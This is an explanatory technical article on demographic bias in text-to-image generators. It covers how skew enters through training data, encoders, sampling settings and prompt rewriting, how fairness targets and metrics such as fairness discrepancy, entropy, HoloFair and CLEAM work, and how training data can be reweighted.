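# Debiasing generative image models: data, training and post-training methods and their trade-offs

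## Where demographic skew enters an image generator

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt. Many prompts, such as "a photo of a nurse", are underspecified, meaning that they mention a person but leave the person's gender, skin tone or age open. The image still has to show someone, and across many images the shares of different groups are often very uneven. Debiasing methods change those shares or how a model depicts each group.

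Beldagli, Aydin and colleagues (2026) measured demographic skew in commercial image generators in *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*. In the summer of 2025 they collected 4,400 images of anaesthesia, pain and intensive care staff from DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Leonardo AI and Gemini, using prompts that gave only a professional role and a number of people. Averaged over roles and products, 68.5% of the people shown looked male, about 70% had light skin and 2.9% had dark skin. Results also varied between products. Leonardo showed an "anesthesia technician" as a woman in 95% of its single-person images, compared with 14% for DALL·E. No single fact about real technicians can explain both percentages, so part of the cause must lie in how people build and run each system.

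Most current image generators share the same basic design. Developers train them on images with captions. When a user enters a prompt, many systems first use a language model to expand or interpret it. A text encoder then turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. A generating network takes the embeddings and random noise as input. A sampling procedure applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time until an image remains. Diffusion models work this way, and the newer flow-matching models follow a similar path from noise to image.

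### Who appears, and how they appear

One identity from probability theory helps in keeping track of what goes wrong at each stage:

p(image | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) × p(image | a, prompt)

Here *a* is an attribute of the depicted person, such as apparent gender, and the sum runs over its possible values. The share factor, p(a | prompt), gives the share of each group among the images for a prompt. The depiction factor, p(image | a, prompt), covers everything else in the picture once the group is fixed, including pose, clothes, setting, facial expression and rendering quality. The formula describes the output, but no component of the network computes the two factors separately, and an intervention aimed at one can easily change the other.

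*Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images* describes the images that Midjourney 5 and ChatGPT-4 returned in April 2024 when asked for a nurse taking care of a patient. The nurses were always women, which is a skew in the share of each gender shown. They also held patients' hands and comforted them instead of carrying out medical treatment, which is a skew in how nurses are depicted. The images changed when the prompt asked for a critical care nurse.

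If a developer adjusts the system until half the nurses are men, the share factor is even, but the women may still be holding patients' hands while the men work the ventilator. Most debiasing methods act on the share factor because a developer can count groups with an attribute classifier (a model that labels the apparent attributes of people in images) and push the counts towards a chosen target. There is no equally simple way to count pose or dress. Research on bias has a similar emphasis. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian et al., 2024) reviewed 36 papers, 32 of which dealt with gender. Of those 32, 23 looked at occupations, while only three looked at stereotypical objects such as ties and handbags, and two at image quality.

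"Bias" in this literature covers several faults. Representation is skewed when the share factor is far from the critic's target. Stereotyping occurs when a model links groups to roles, traits or surroundings that the prompt did not ask for. It mostly concerns the depiction factor, but the two faults can overlap. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where "a person stealing" yields dark-skinned figures as an example of stereotyping, although the formula above would class it as a skewed share.

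A model amplifies demographic skew when its outputs are more skewed than its training data, for example when women make up a quarter of the engineers in the training images but about a tenth of those in the generated images. To show amplification, researchers have to count how often each group appears in the training data. Comparing outputs with employment statistics is not enough, because the model may be copying training data that is already more skewed than the workforce.

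Unequal image quality across groups is a rendering fault, and it could occur even if a generator produced every group in exactly the intended share. Smith and colleagues cite generated figures with white torsos and black limbs.

### From captions to the generating network

Demographic skew can enter an image generator through its training images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used automatic detectors and classifiers to analyse the people in a public set of about 400 million captioned web images. Of the roughly 200 million detected people large enough to label, about 42% were classified as male and 35% as female. White people were the largest racial group, at about 28%, roughly four times the next largest, but more than half of the people showed no usable cue to their race. The racial figures are uncertain because even two human annotators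 reached only κ = 0.654 with each other (1 is perfect agreement), slightly above their agreement with the classifier (0.638).

The associations between words and people in the captions matter more than the seven-point gap between men and women, which could not by itself produce a generator whose nurses are all women. In captions containing any of 63 crime-related words, the share of men rose by 57% over their baseline in the dataset, and the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern tripled. Only 17% of the images with people showed both a man and a woman, so the words of a caption are usually associated with one gender. These associations also supply the content of the depiction factor. Girrbach and colleagues found firearms and the military among the themes most strongly tied to Middle Eastern men, and flowers, pregnancy and beauty pageants among those tied to white women. A linear fit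 on how often words and genders occur together predicts 60–70% of the variation in gender bias in the models they tested, leaving much to be explained by later stages.

Skew can enter through the text encoder, which has its own training data. Many generators use CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common space so that matching pairs lie close together, and developers often leave the encoder unchanged while they train the rest. *Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) compared CLIP's scores for pictures of male and female medical professionals. On average, the pictures of men scored 0.02 higher for the prompt "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". The embedding of "nurse" is therefore closer to pictures of women before the generator draws anything. The same skew distorts the CLIP score, a common automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt. A generator that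 draws only male doctors and only female nurses scores more than 5% higher than a balanced one, so selecting models by CLIP score can favour stereotyped output.

The generating network receives the embeddings through cross-attention, which connects the words of the prompt to the developing picture. The network can also add skew without any text. Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, trained a series of networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces of which 58.3% are women, and generated 10,000 images. The output was 59.7% female with two encoding blocks (the layers that compress an image into more abstract features), 62.8% with four and 71.2% with six. A two-block network enlarged to roughly the size of the six-block one stayed at 59.2%, so depth appears to be responsible rather than the number of parameters.

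Hakemi and colleagues explain this by analogy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar known cases. The larger group wins more often as more neighbours vote. They argue that deeper networks merge neighbouring training examples into broader clusters, and that noise falling into a mixed cluster tends to become an image from the larger group. The experiment shows amplification clearly because the data stay fixed and the training share is known. But the networks took no prompts and were trained on faces and handwritten digits, so the effect may differ in size in a large commercial generator.

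Many models work on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. Smith and colleagues argue that this compression may discard details of skin tone or facial structure that are rare in the training data, and that later stages could not restore them. Image quality would then differ between groups, though Smith and colleagues give no measurements to support this.

### Sampling as a cause outside the data

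After training, somebody still has to choose how to run the model. The most familiar setting is the guidance scale, which controls how hard each step pushes the image towards the prompt. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = ε(x, ∅) + w × [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here x is the half-finished image, ε the predicted noise and w the guidance scale. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under idealised assumptions, guidance amounts to drawing images in proportion to p(x) × p(c | x)^w. The exponent w affects demographic shares. Suppose that with an empty prompt a model draws equal numbers of men and women, and that a picture of a woman fits the word "nurse" twice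 as well as a picture of a man. At w = 1, women outnumber men two to one. At w = 3, the ratio is 2³, or eight to one, so the share of women rises from 67% to 89% without any change to the model's weights.

Real samplers depart from the ideal, but their demographic mix also shifts with the guidance scale. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales from 1 to 5. On a version of FLUX.2, a recent open model, the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across those scales averaged 15.9 percentage points. They propose splitting total bias into a model bias, measured at one reference scale, and a guidance bias, the change in bias when the user moves away from that scale.

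For occupations that employ mostly men in the United States, guidance on FLUX.2 exaggerated the majority in 96.2% of the combinations of occupation and prompt wording that Kim and colleagues tested, compared with 39.6% for occupations that employ mostly women. They attribute the difference to the empty prompt. Given an empty prompt, the model tends to draw women, and because the guidance formula subtracts the empty-prompt prediction, guidance pushes images away from women. Shifting the empty prompt towards men removed much of the asymmetry, which is stronger evidence for this explanation than a correlation would have been.

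Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, first released in December 2025, also varied the other sampler settings. Because the trained model stays fixed, any change in the output must come from the sampler. They measured ρ, the fraction of images in which the attribute matches the stereotype or, in the artificial datasets, the planted association. They trained small models on digits with matching background colours and on BFFHQ, a face dataset in which about 95% of the "young" faces are female and about 95% of the "old" faces are male. They also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and had a vision-language model label each face as male or not.

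Higher guidance raised ρ. In the small models, it raised ρ from below the level of the training data to above it, so the same weights can appear to reduce bias or amplify it depending on the guidance setting. The number of denoising steps had a similar effect. For the lawyers, ρ rose from 0.949 to 0.987 across step counts between 6 and 250, so women fell from about 5% of the images to just over 1%. An automatic score of image quality levelled off early while ρ kept rising. In one coloured-digit model, changing only the step count moved ρ from 0.46 to 0.74, with little visible change in the digits.

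The third setting was fresh noise, which some samplers add back between steps. Roos and colleagues had expected noise to scatter the process towards rarer images and so reduce bias, but in the small models more noise went with higher ρ. The noise mattered only in the middle of the process, after the image is pure noise and before only fine detail remains, presumably because the biased feature takes shape then. They now suggest that most paths from noise to image end in a stereotypical picture, so a random jump between paths will usually land on one that does. For the step count, they suggest that taking a few coarse steps introduces numerical errors, which happen to steer some images towards rare outcomes.

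Both explanations remain conjectures, and the experiments mostly varied one setting at a time. Roos and colleagues also did not establish the share of women among lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, so the lawyer result cannot count as amplification. Even so, a bias figure for a model means little without the sampler settings used to produce it. If a debiasing method is tested against a baseline with different settings, the apparent improvement may come from the settings rather than the method. Changing the settings did not remove the skew, since 95% of the lawyers were still men at the most favourable step count.

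### Rewritten prompts

The last entry point is the processing of the prompt before image generation, a step developers usually add late in a system's development. Newer generators often pass the user's words through a large language model, which follows a standing instruction called a system prompt and adds detail that a short request lacks. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators of this design with four that use older encoders. The language-model group followed prompts more closely and produced images of people with more demographic skew. The eight systems also differ in size and training data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of language models themselves.

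Park and colleagues ran a more telling test within single systems, removing the system prompt from neutral prompts such as "a botanist". The gender associations in the embeddings weakened, while similarity to the original prompt hardly changed. When they decoded the embeddings back into text, the version with the system prompt often contained gendered words that were not in the user's prompt. The decoded text and the finished image agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time. Some of that agreement would arise by chance because both lean towards the same groups, so the figure suggests that bias can pass through the embeddings into the image but doesn't measure how much does.

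### Where developers can intervene

Skew can be corrected at any stage that can add it. The choice of stage depends largely on access, because a company can retrain its own model, while an outside customer may control only the prompt.

| Point of intervention | What changes | Factor it mainly moves | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The mix of training images and their captions | Share and depiction | The dataset and a training run |
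| Training | The goal of training, often in a further round on a finished model | Share | Weights, computing power and usually an attribute classifier |
| Finished weights | Selected associations or internal features | Share | Weights |
| Generation | Guidance, sampler settings or features of each image in progress | Share | Control of the sampling process |
| Prompt | The words or instructions that reach the text encoder | Share, and depiction if the words describe pose or setting | Access to the text input |

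## Choosing a target distribution and measuring distance from it

Before correcting skewed outputs, a developer has to choose a target distribution, which is the set of proportions the outputs should have. Researchers disagree about which target to use, and a generator that does well against one can do badly against another. Smith and colleagues found three main targets in the literature: demographic parity, proportional representation and equal quality for every group.

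### Rival targets

Demographic parity gives every group an equal share, whatever the real-world figures. The prompt "a nurse" does not specify a gender, so on this view there is no reason to favour women in the images. Smith and colleagues also cite studies in which images changed people's beliefs about how common a group is in real life. If images have this effect, a generator that reproduces today's workforce may help preserve it. Parity requires no outside statistics, but it requires a list of groups, and the list determines the shares. With seven racial categories, each gets 14.3% of the images. If a researcher merges two of them, the merged category gets 16.7%, or about 8.3% for each original group if split evenly.

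Proportional representation copies real-world shares, such as workforce statistics. Its appeal is accuracy, but current models often fall well short of this target. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg analysis in which women appeared in about 3% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's images of a "judge", although 34% of US judges are women. In another study that Smith and colleagues describe, only 8 of 43 occupations fell within a ±5% band around US workforce figures. Raising the share of women in the judge images from 3% to 34% would meet the proportional target but still miss parity by 16 percentage points.

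The target also requires choosing a country and a year, which prompts rarely specify. For some prompts, such as "an attractive person", there are no official demographic statistics. For "a thief", a developer could use arrest or conviction figures, but the images would then reproduce any unfairness in policing.

Equal quality, which Smith and colleagues call performance parity, requires images to be equally realistic and faithful to the prompt regardless of who they show. It is compatible with either of the other targets. Researchers usually test it by comparing automatic scores between groups, but CLIP's gender associations can distort that comparison. According to Smith and colleagues, most of these studies aim for a gap of zero without accounting for uncertainty, which makes it hard to tell a real difference from noise.

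A related test is whether a model's images match an attribute named in the prompt. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from TikTok, tested nine models on prompts such as "a female lawyer". On average, gender did not match the request in 2.9% of images, and skin tone did not match in 66.8%. Some of the skin-tone mismatches may be labelling errors, since skin tone is much harder to classify than gender. Still, a good score on neutral prompts doesn't guarantee that a model will follow explicit requests.

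Many researchers doubt that any single balance is correct. Smith and colleagues object to treating either a 50/50 split or workforce statistics as a self-evident universal ideal, and note that a system can reach 50/50 while still serving one group badly. In *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024) argue that developers must specify fairness separately for each concept. They found that ChatGPT with DALL·E 3 varied gender well for "successful business leader" but poorly for "poor person".

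Users also vary in how much diversity they want. In *POET* (2025), a study of a tool that diversifies image prompts, this depended heavily on the task and on participants' own ideas of what was normal. Many actively resisted stereotypes when they were promoting tourism or inventing fictional characters. *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people, who described or sketched what they imagined for prompts such as "a photo of a French person" before seeing what three models produced. Such interviews can show where a model departs from people's expectations, but they can't determine the target distribution by themselves, because those expectations may contain the same stereotypes as the model.

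### Naming a target and naming a threshold

Smith and colleagues use "target fairness" for work that names a target distribution without stating how close to it a model must come. "Threshold fairness" also requires a tolerance and a rule for passing or failing, ideally with allowance for measurement uncertainty. They consider a target sufficient for exploratory audits and for comparing models. A claim that a method has achieved fairness needs a threshold, since otherwise an author can present any reduction in the distance from the target as success.

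The survey's clearest examples of threshold fairness are Jin and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues. Several well-known debiasing methods train towards an explicit target but set no threshold. Setting one is harder because researchers must defend a number as well as a target, then show that the result is not due to random seeds or mislabelled images. Most papers in the survey do not defend even their targets, so it is unsurprising that few set thresholds.

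Jin and colleagues compute a bias score as follows:

b = (1/Z) × Σₖ |share of group k − target share of group k|

Z is the largest value the sum could take, so b runs from 0 to 1. With two genders and a 50/50 target, b is the difference between the two shares. A model fails if b reaches 0.2. Jin and colleagues derive this limit from the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. Their limit is more lenient than the original rule, because b reaches 0.2 at a 60/40 split, where the smaller group appears only two-thirds as often as the larger one. Applied literally, the four-fifths rule would set the limit at about 56/44, where b is 0.11.

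None of the nine models met even the lenient limit overall. DALL·E 3 came closest with a score of 0.477, the average of its scores for gender (0.360) and skin tone (0.594). Openjourney v4 had the lowest skin-tone bias (0.435) but one of the higher gender scores (0.728), so the ranking depends on which attribute is measured.

Cheng and colleagues instead limit how long a group can go without appearing. For a given concept, each group must appear within the first β relevant images, and after each appearance it must appear again within the next β. With two groups and β = 10, a group could make up as little as a tenth of the images. With β = 2, the groups must strictly alternate. The rule applies to even the worst stretch of images that users receive. With β = 10, a generator that picked men and women by fair coin toss would eventually fail by producing ten men in a row. Only a system that tracks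 its past images can guarantee a pass, so Cheng and colleagues combine the rule with a monitor that alters prompts.

### Measures of distance

Debiasing papers often report fairness discrepancy (FD), the straight-line distance between the achieved shares and the target shares:

FD = √( Σₖ (achieved shareₖ − target shareₖ)² )

Researchers usually compute fairness discrepancy (FD) against equal shares for all groups, but the formula works with any target. Its maximum depends on the number of groups. With equal shares as the target, a model that shows only one group scores 0.71 if there are two groups and 0.89 if there are five, so FD values for gender and race are not directly comparable.

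Normalised entropy avoids that problem. For K groups with shares pₖ, it is:

h = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ / log K

It equals 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when only one group appears, so higher is better, unlike with FD. The table compares the measures on the same two-group splits, with a 50/50 target.

| Split | FD | Normalised difference (b) | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
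| 60/40 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 70/30 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 80/20 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 90/10 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 100/0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |

FD and b rise by the same amount at every step, whereas entropy hardly changes near parity and drops steeply as the smaller group vanishes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues, who published the *HoloFair* benchmark in May 2026, prefer entropy for this reason. They argue that erasing a group is worse than an ordinary ten-point shift, and that a linear measure scores the two the same. But entropy gives a 60/40 split an almost perfect score. It also assumes demographic parity as the target, so it can't measure distance from workforce statistics, and it doesn't show which group dominates.

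All of these measures can miss a severe skew if the researcher pools images from different prompts. Suppose a model returns 100 images of women for "nurse" and 100 of men for "engineer". The pooled set is 50/50, with an FD of 0 and an entropy of 1, but each prompt alone has an FD of 0.71 and an entropy of 0. The pooled set would still be 50/50 if all the nurses were men and all the engineers were women.

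Scoring each prompt before combining the results avoids this problem. Lyu and colleagues take the absolute difference between the numbers of men and women for each prompt, divide it by the total number of men and women, and average the results over all prompts. The nurse and engineer model scores 1, the maximum. They applied this measure to 100 prompts with 20 images each, using human annotators to label gender. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) scored 0.752 over all prompts and 0.907 on professions alone. Across the three models they tested, 31.7% of prompt-model pairs produced only men.

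*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on its image generator, uses a simpler per-prompt measure, the percentage of prompts whose images all fall into one category of gender, age or skin tone. It detects the nurse and engineer problem, but a single male nurse among a hundred would be enough to stop "nurse" from counting toward the gender percentage.

An average over prompts can still hide very bad results on a few of them, so some researchers report a worst-case score. This may be the lowest score over all prompts or a low percentile, which depends less on one extreme result.

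### Default prompts and trigger words in HoloFair

Chen and colleagues built HoloFair to find models that look balanced by default but become skewed when the prompt describes a person's character or status. Its 300 neutral prompts ask for a person, and another 450 add a trigger word or a close variant of one. The nine trigger words are "aggressive", "compassionate", "gentle", "intelligent", "poor", "professional", "successful", "trustworthy" and "unprofessional". They are meant to cover warmth and competence, the two dimensions of a well-known psychological model of stereotypes. Each model generates 20 images per prompt, which gives 6,000 neutral images and 1,000 for each trigger word.

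The benchmark score combines these images in four steps:

1. Attribute classifiers label gender (two groups), age (three) and race (five), and the researchers compute the normalised entropy of each attribute.
2. The geometric mean of the three entropies on neutral prompts is the intrinsic diversity score, ID. A geometric mean multiplies the values and takes the root, so a high score for gender cannot make up for a near-zero score for race.
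3. The same calculation for each trigger word gives nine more scores. Their 10th percentile, called CA₀.₁₀, serves as a near-worst-case score.
4. The final score, the Multi-attribute, Group-wise Bias Index (MGBI), is √(ID × CA₀.₁₀).

SDXL had the highest ID of the eight models, at 0.819, so an audit restricted to neutral prompts would have ranked it first. But its CA₀.₁₀ was the second-lowest, at 0.287. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.686 on ID and 0.670 on CA₀.₁₀. The resulting MGBI was 0.678 for FLUX.1-dev, the best of the eight, and 0.484 for SDXL, which ranked seventh.

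The individual entropies show where SDXL's diversity goes:

| Prompts | Model | Gender | Age | Race | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | SDXL | 0.997 | 0.652 | 0.844 | 0.819 |
| Neutral | FLUX.1-dev | 0.810 | 0.622 | 0.641 | 0.686 |
| "Successful" | SDXL | 0.469 | 0.190 | 0.196 | 0.259 |
| "Successful" | FLUX.1-dev | 0.958 | 0.624 | 0.609 | 0.714 |
| "Professional" | SDXL | 0.937 | 0.268 | 0.360 | 0.449 |
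| "Professional" | FLUX.1-dev | 0.984 | 0.662 | 0.593 | 0.729 |

On neutral prompts, SDXL shows men and women almost equally often. With the word "successful", its gender entropy falls to that of a 90/10 split, and most of the variety in age and race disappears as well. With "professional", gender stays fairly balanced, but age and race become much less varied. The figure of 0.287 lies between the scores for the two worst words, "successful" (0.259) and "aggressive" (0.293), and is not the score for any one word.

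FLUX.1-dev is moderately skewed in race and age on every kind of prompt, and the trigger words barely change the skew. Its high MGBI therefore reflects consistency across prompts more than balance. A company whose users mostly type "a person" might reasonably prefer SDXL's profile. Chen and colleagues measured the collapse but did not trace its cause. The collapse resembles the word associations that Girrbach and colleagues found in training captions.

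The gap between SDXL and FLUX.1-dev is too large to be due to sampling error, since their 95% intervals for CA₀.₁₀ are 0.259 to 0.360 and 0.657 to 0.684 respectively. The target is easier to question. HoloFair gives equal weight to three age groups (under 30, 30 to 59, and 60 or over), so a perfect score for "a successful person" requires as many people under 30 as people 60 or over. All eight models scored between 0.55 and 0.66 for age on neutral prompts. A model that split its images evenly between two age groups and never showed the third would score 0.63.

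### Classifier error and small samples

Nearly all these figures depend on an attribute classifier, whose mistakes can make a skewed set of images look more balanced than it is. If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time for both men and women, and is given 90 images of men and 10 of women, it labels 9 of the men as women and 1 of the women as a man. It therefore counts 82 men and 18 women, which lowers the measured FD by a fifth, from 0.57 to 0.45. A true 50/50 split would still be measured as 50/50, because the classifier would mislabel equal numbers of men and women.

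Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, turned this reasoning into a correction called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement). Let p be the true share of men, and let α_m and α_w be the classifier's accuracy on men and on women. The expected observed share of men is then:

observed = p × α_m + (1 − p) × (1 − α_w)

Solving for p gives the correction:

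p = (observed − (1 − α_w)) / (α_m + α_w − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90, the true share. Applying the same formula to both ends of a confidence interval corrects the interval too. This widens it, here by a quarter, because an imperfect classifier provides less information. With three or more groups, the researcher needs a table of how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others, and solves a set of linear equations.

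Teo and colleagues tested CLEAM on images with human labels. In one set of faces from StyleGAN2, an older generator, 64.2% were women. A classifier that recognised 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men put the share at 53.2%, close to parity, while CLEAM estimated 63.6%. Better classifiers make smaller errors but still make them. For Stable Diffusion's images of "an individual", a classifier with an average accuracy of 98.7% put the share of women at 20.3% when the true share was 18.6%, and CLEAM estimated 18.7%. Changing the neutral wording had a far larger effect than the classifier's error here, as replacing "an individual" with "a person" raised the true share of women to 54.8%.

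Some earlier debiasing papers reported relative improvements of 0.32%, 0.75% and 2.35%. Teo and colleagues compared these with the error of at least 4.98% that they found in a similar set-up. The improvements could still be real, since the same classifier error affects both models being compared, but such small differences are weak evidence without an interval corrected for that error.

CLEAM works only if the classifier's measured accuracy holds for the images under study. Teo and colleagues measured accuracy on real photographs and found it close to the accuracy on generated images. Chen and colleagues, however, found that a classifier they trained only on FairFace, a set of labelled photographs, identified gender correctly in 87.2% of generated images. Training on a broader set that included about 20,000 generated portraits raised this to 97.9%. A debiasing method could also change how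 easy faces are to classify, for example by exaggerating gendered features, and accuracy measured beforehand would then give the wrong correction. The same error affects measurements of a method's side effects on other attributes.

CLEAM also does not deal with images that have no clear label. Lyu and colleagues found that 12.48% of their 6,000 images showed no person, several people or no visible face, so annotators could not assign a gender. The plain CLIP classifier labels these images anyway. A stricter version discards any image on which CLIP is less than 90% confident. It correctly classified 98.2% of the images it kept, but it also discarded four-fifths of the usable ones. As a result, it overstated the skew of one model, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, by 26.95% and ranked it second for bias when it was the least biased of the three. Lyu and colleagues got within 1.23% of the human result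 for every model by using a face detector and a person detector to remove unclear images before classifying gender with CLIP.

Small samples probably made the strict filter's error worse. Any score built on absolute differences is too high when there are few images, because chance seldom produces an exact tie. With 20 images per prompt, a perfectly balanced generator would have an average difference of about 0.18, just under the level at which Jin and colleagues fail a model. With 400 images it would be 0.04. The strict filter left roughly three images per prompt, and with three, even a balanced generator would average 0.5. Small samples also inflate counts of one-sided prompts. If the true split is 90/10, a batch of 20 images will contain only the majority group about 12% of the time.

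### What the categories leave out

The gender classifiers in these studies recognise only men and women. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this risks marginalising non-binary people, but kept the binary because the tools they were testing support no other categories. A generator that never depicts a recognisably non-binary person can still get a perfect score. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (2024), a study of users across gender identities and nationalities, recorded complaints that such scores cannot capture, including erasure and dehumanisation. Participants also ranked Stable Diffusion's images of a "person" by how well each matched their own idea of a person. They usually placed one of the images most typical of the model's output among the poor matches.

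Race categories raise a different difficulty because their boundaries are social and labellers disagree about them. HoloFair merges Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others" because human annotators agreed least about these two groups and classifiers often misclassified them. The merger makes the labels more reliable but hides any skew between the two groups. If a model replaced every Latino person with a Middle Eastern one when prompted with the word "aggressive", its score would not change. This is a serious gap, because Girrbach and colleagues found a link between crime-related captions and people perceived as Middle Eastern.

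Jin and colleagues measure skin tone instead, using the ten shades of the Monk scale grouped into five bands. This avoids assigning anyone a race, but colour depends on lighting, and the shades are unevenly spaced. Methods that match a face to the nearest shade put too many people in the middle of the scale. On a set of generated portraits, one earlier such method had a precision of 36%, even when a label one shade off counted as correct. A classifier that also used facial structure reached 90%. Skin tone also can't replace race as a measure when the stereotype concerns facial features, dress or setting.

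Finally, most scores treat each attribute separately. If half the people in a model's images are women and half are dark-skinned, the model could still be showing only light-skinned women and dark-skinned men. HoloFair would not detect this, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Counting every combination becomes impractical as attributes are added, so Cheng and colleagues suggest checking only that each pair of values, such as "elderly" and "female", appears at least once. Even by this weak test, GLM-4 covered less than 35% of the pairs.

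## Rebalancing and reweighting the training data

An image generator learns from its training examples which kinds of people to associate with which words, so a developer can try to change its outputs by changing the images, their captions, or how much each example counts during training. How well this works depends on how closely the outputs follow the data.

### How closely outputs follow the data

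Girrbach and colleagues tested the link on Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, using a large set of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among LAION-400M images captioned with that word that showed only women or only men, then the share among images they generated for the same word. The two shares correlated at 0.80. Allowing for a curved relationship explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation than the linear fit described earlier. Some of the remaining variation may come from indirect associations, where a word picks up the gender of other words it often appears with.

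A high correlation can't show whether a model copies the skew in its data or exaggerates it. A model that pushed every word half as far again from 50/50 would still fit a straight line. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the size of the gap instead. They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, and compared them with 500 training images per occupation whose captions named it. For each occupation they calculated:

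amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average was 12.57 percentage points, excluding occupations that leaned towards men in one set and women in the other.

Much of the gap arose because the prompts omitted gender, while many training captions stated it. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, but 59.5% of the captions did. Captions also mentioned gender more often when it was unexpected. For example, 68% of the captions for female mechanics did so, compared with 30% for male mechanics. As a result, the images whose captions omitted gender were more skewed than the rest. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images, but 40% where the caption gave a gender and 10% where it did not. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated, the same share as in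 the training images whose captions omitted gender.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |

Matching the texts therefore removed about two-thirds of the raw gap. The remaining gap ranged from 1.11 points for the prompt "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues also used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the model's amplification because many of the captions specify the gender to draw. Amplification was 2.05 points with captions that did not specify gender.

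Developers need to balance groups among the images whose captions resemble users' prompts, because balancing them across the whole dataset may not be enough. Suppose a developer adds photographs captioned "female engineer" until half of all the engineers in the dataset are women. The images captioned simply "engineer" are still 90% male, and they match the prompt "an engineer" most closely, so the output may hardly change.

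Collecting more web data is unlikely to reduce bias on its own. In *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark covering eight generators, PixArt tended towards discriminatory depictions about as much as models trained on far more data. *BiasIG* suggests this is because the associations in the data matter more than its scale. PixArt is only one model, but the result fits the association between words and people that Girrbach and colleagues measured.

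### Weighting examples with and without labels

If every image has a gender label, rebalancing is simple arithmetic. Suppose 100 images have the caption "nurse" and 90 of them show women. To reach parity, a developer can discard 80 of the women or use each man nine times. The developer can also keep all the images and multiply each one's training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by a weight:

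weight = target share / actual share

This gives a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for each image of a woman and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for each image of a man. On average, a weight of five has the same effect as five copies of the image. Large weights make training depend on fewer examples. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 36 here, so the 100 weighted images carry about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

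Most web images have no labels describing the people in them. *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to rebalance a generator's training data without such labels, using an older statistical technique called importance reweighting. The developer needs a reference set, usually small, that already has the desired mix of people. The people in it don't need labels, but the developer must know which images belong to the reference set and which to the large biased set.

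The aim is to minimise the average loss over the reference distribution, p_ref, although most of the images come from the biased distribution, p_biased. Multiplying and dividing by p_biased gives:

Σₓ p_ref(x) × loss(x) = Σₓ p_biased(x) × [p_ref(x) / p_biased(x)] × loss(x)

The left side is the average the developer wants. The right side is an average over the biased data, with each image weighted by w(x) = p_ref(x) / p_biased(x). Nobody can calculate these two probabilities for a photograph, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The developer trains it on equal numbers of images from both sets to predict which set an image came from. By Bayes' rule, an ideal classifier's probability for "reference" is:

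c(x) = p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_biased(x)]

Its odds are therefore the weight:

c(x) / [1 − c(x)] = p_ref(x) / p_biased(x) = w(x)

If the classifier is trained on unequal numbers of images from the two sets, the developer multiplies the odds by the number of biased images divided by the number of reference images. The developer then trains the generator on both sets, giving each reference image a weight of 1. If the sets differ only in their shares of men and women, an ideal classifier produces the same weights as in the nurse example, 0.56 and 5, without any gender labels.

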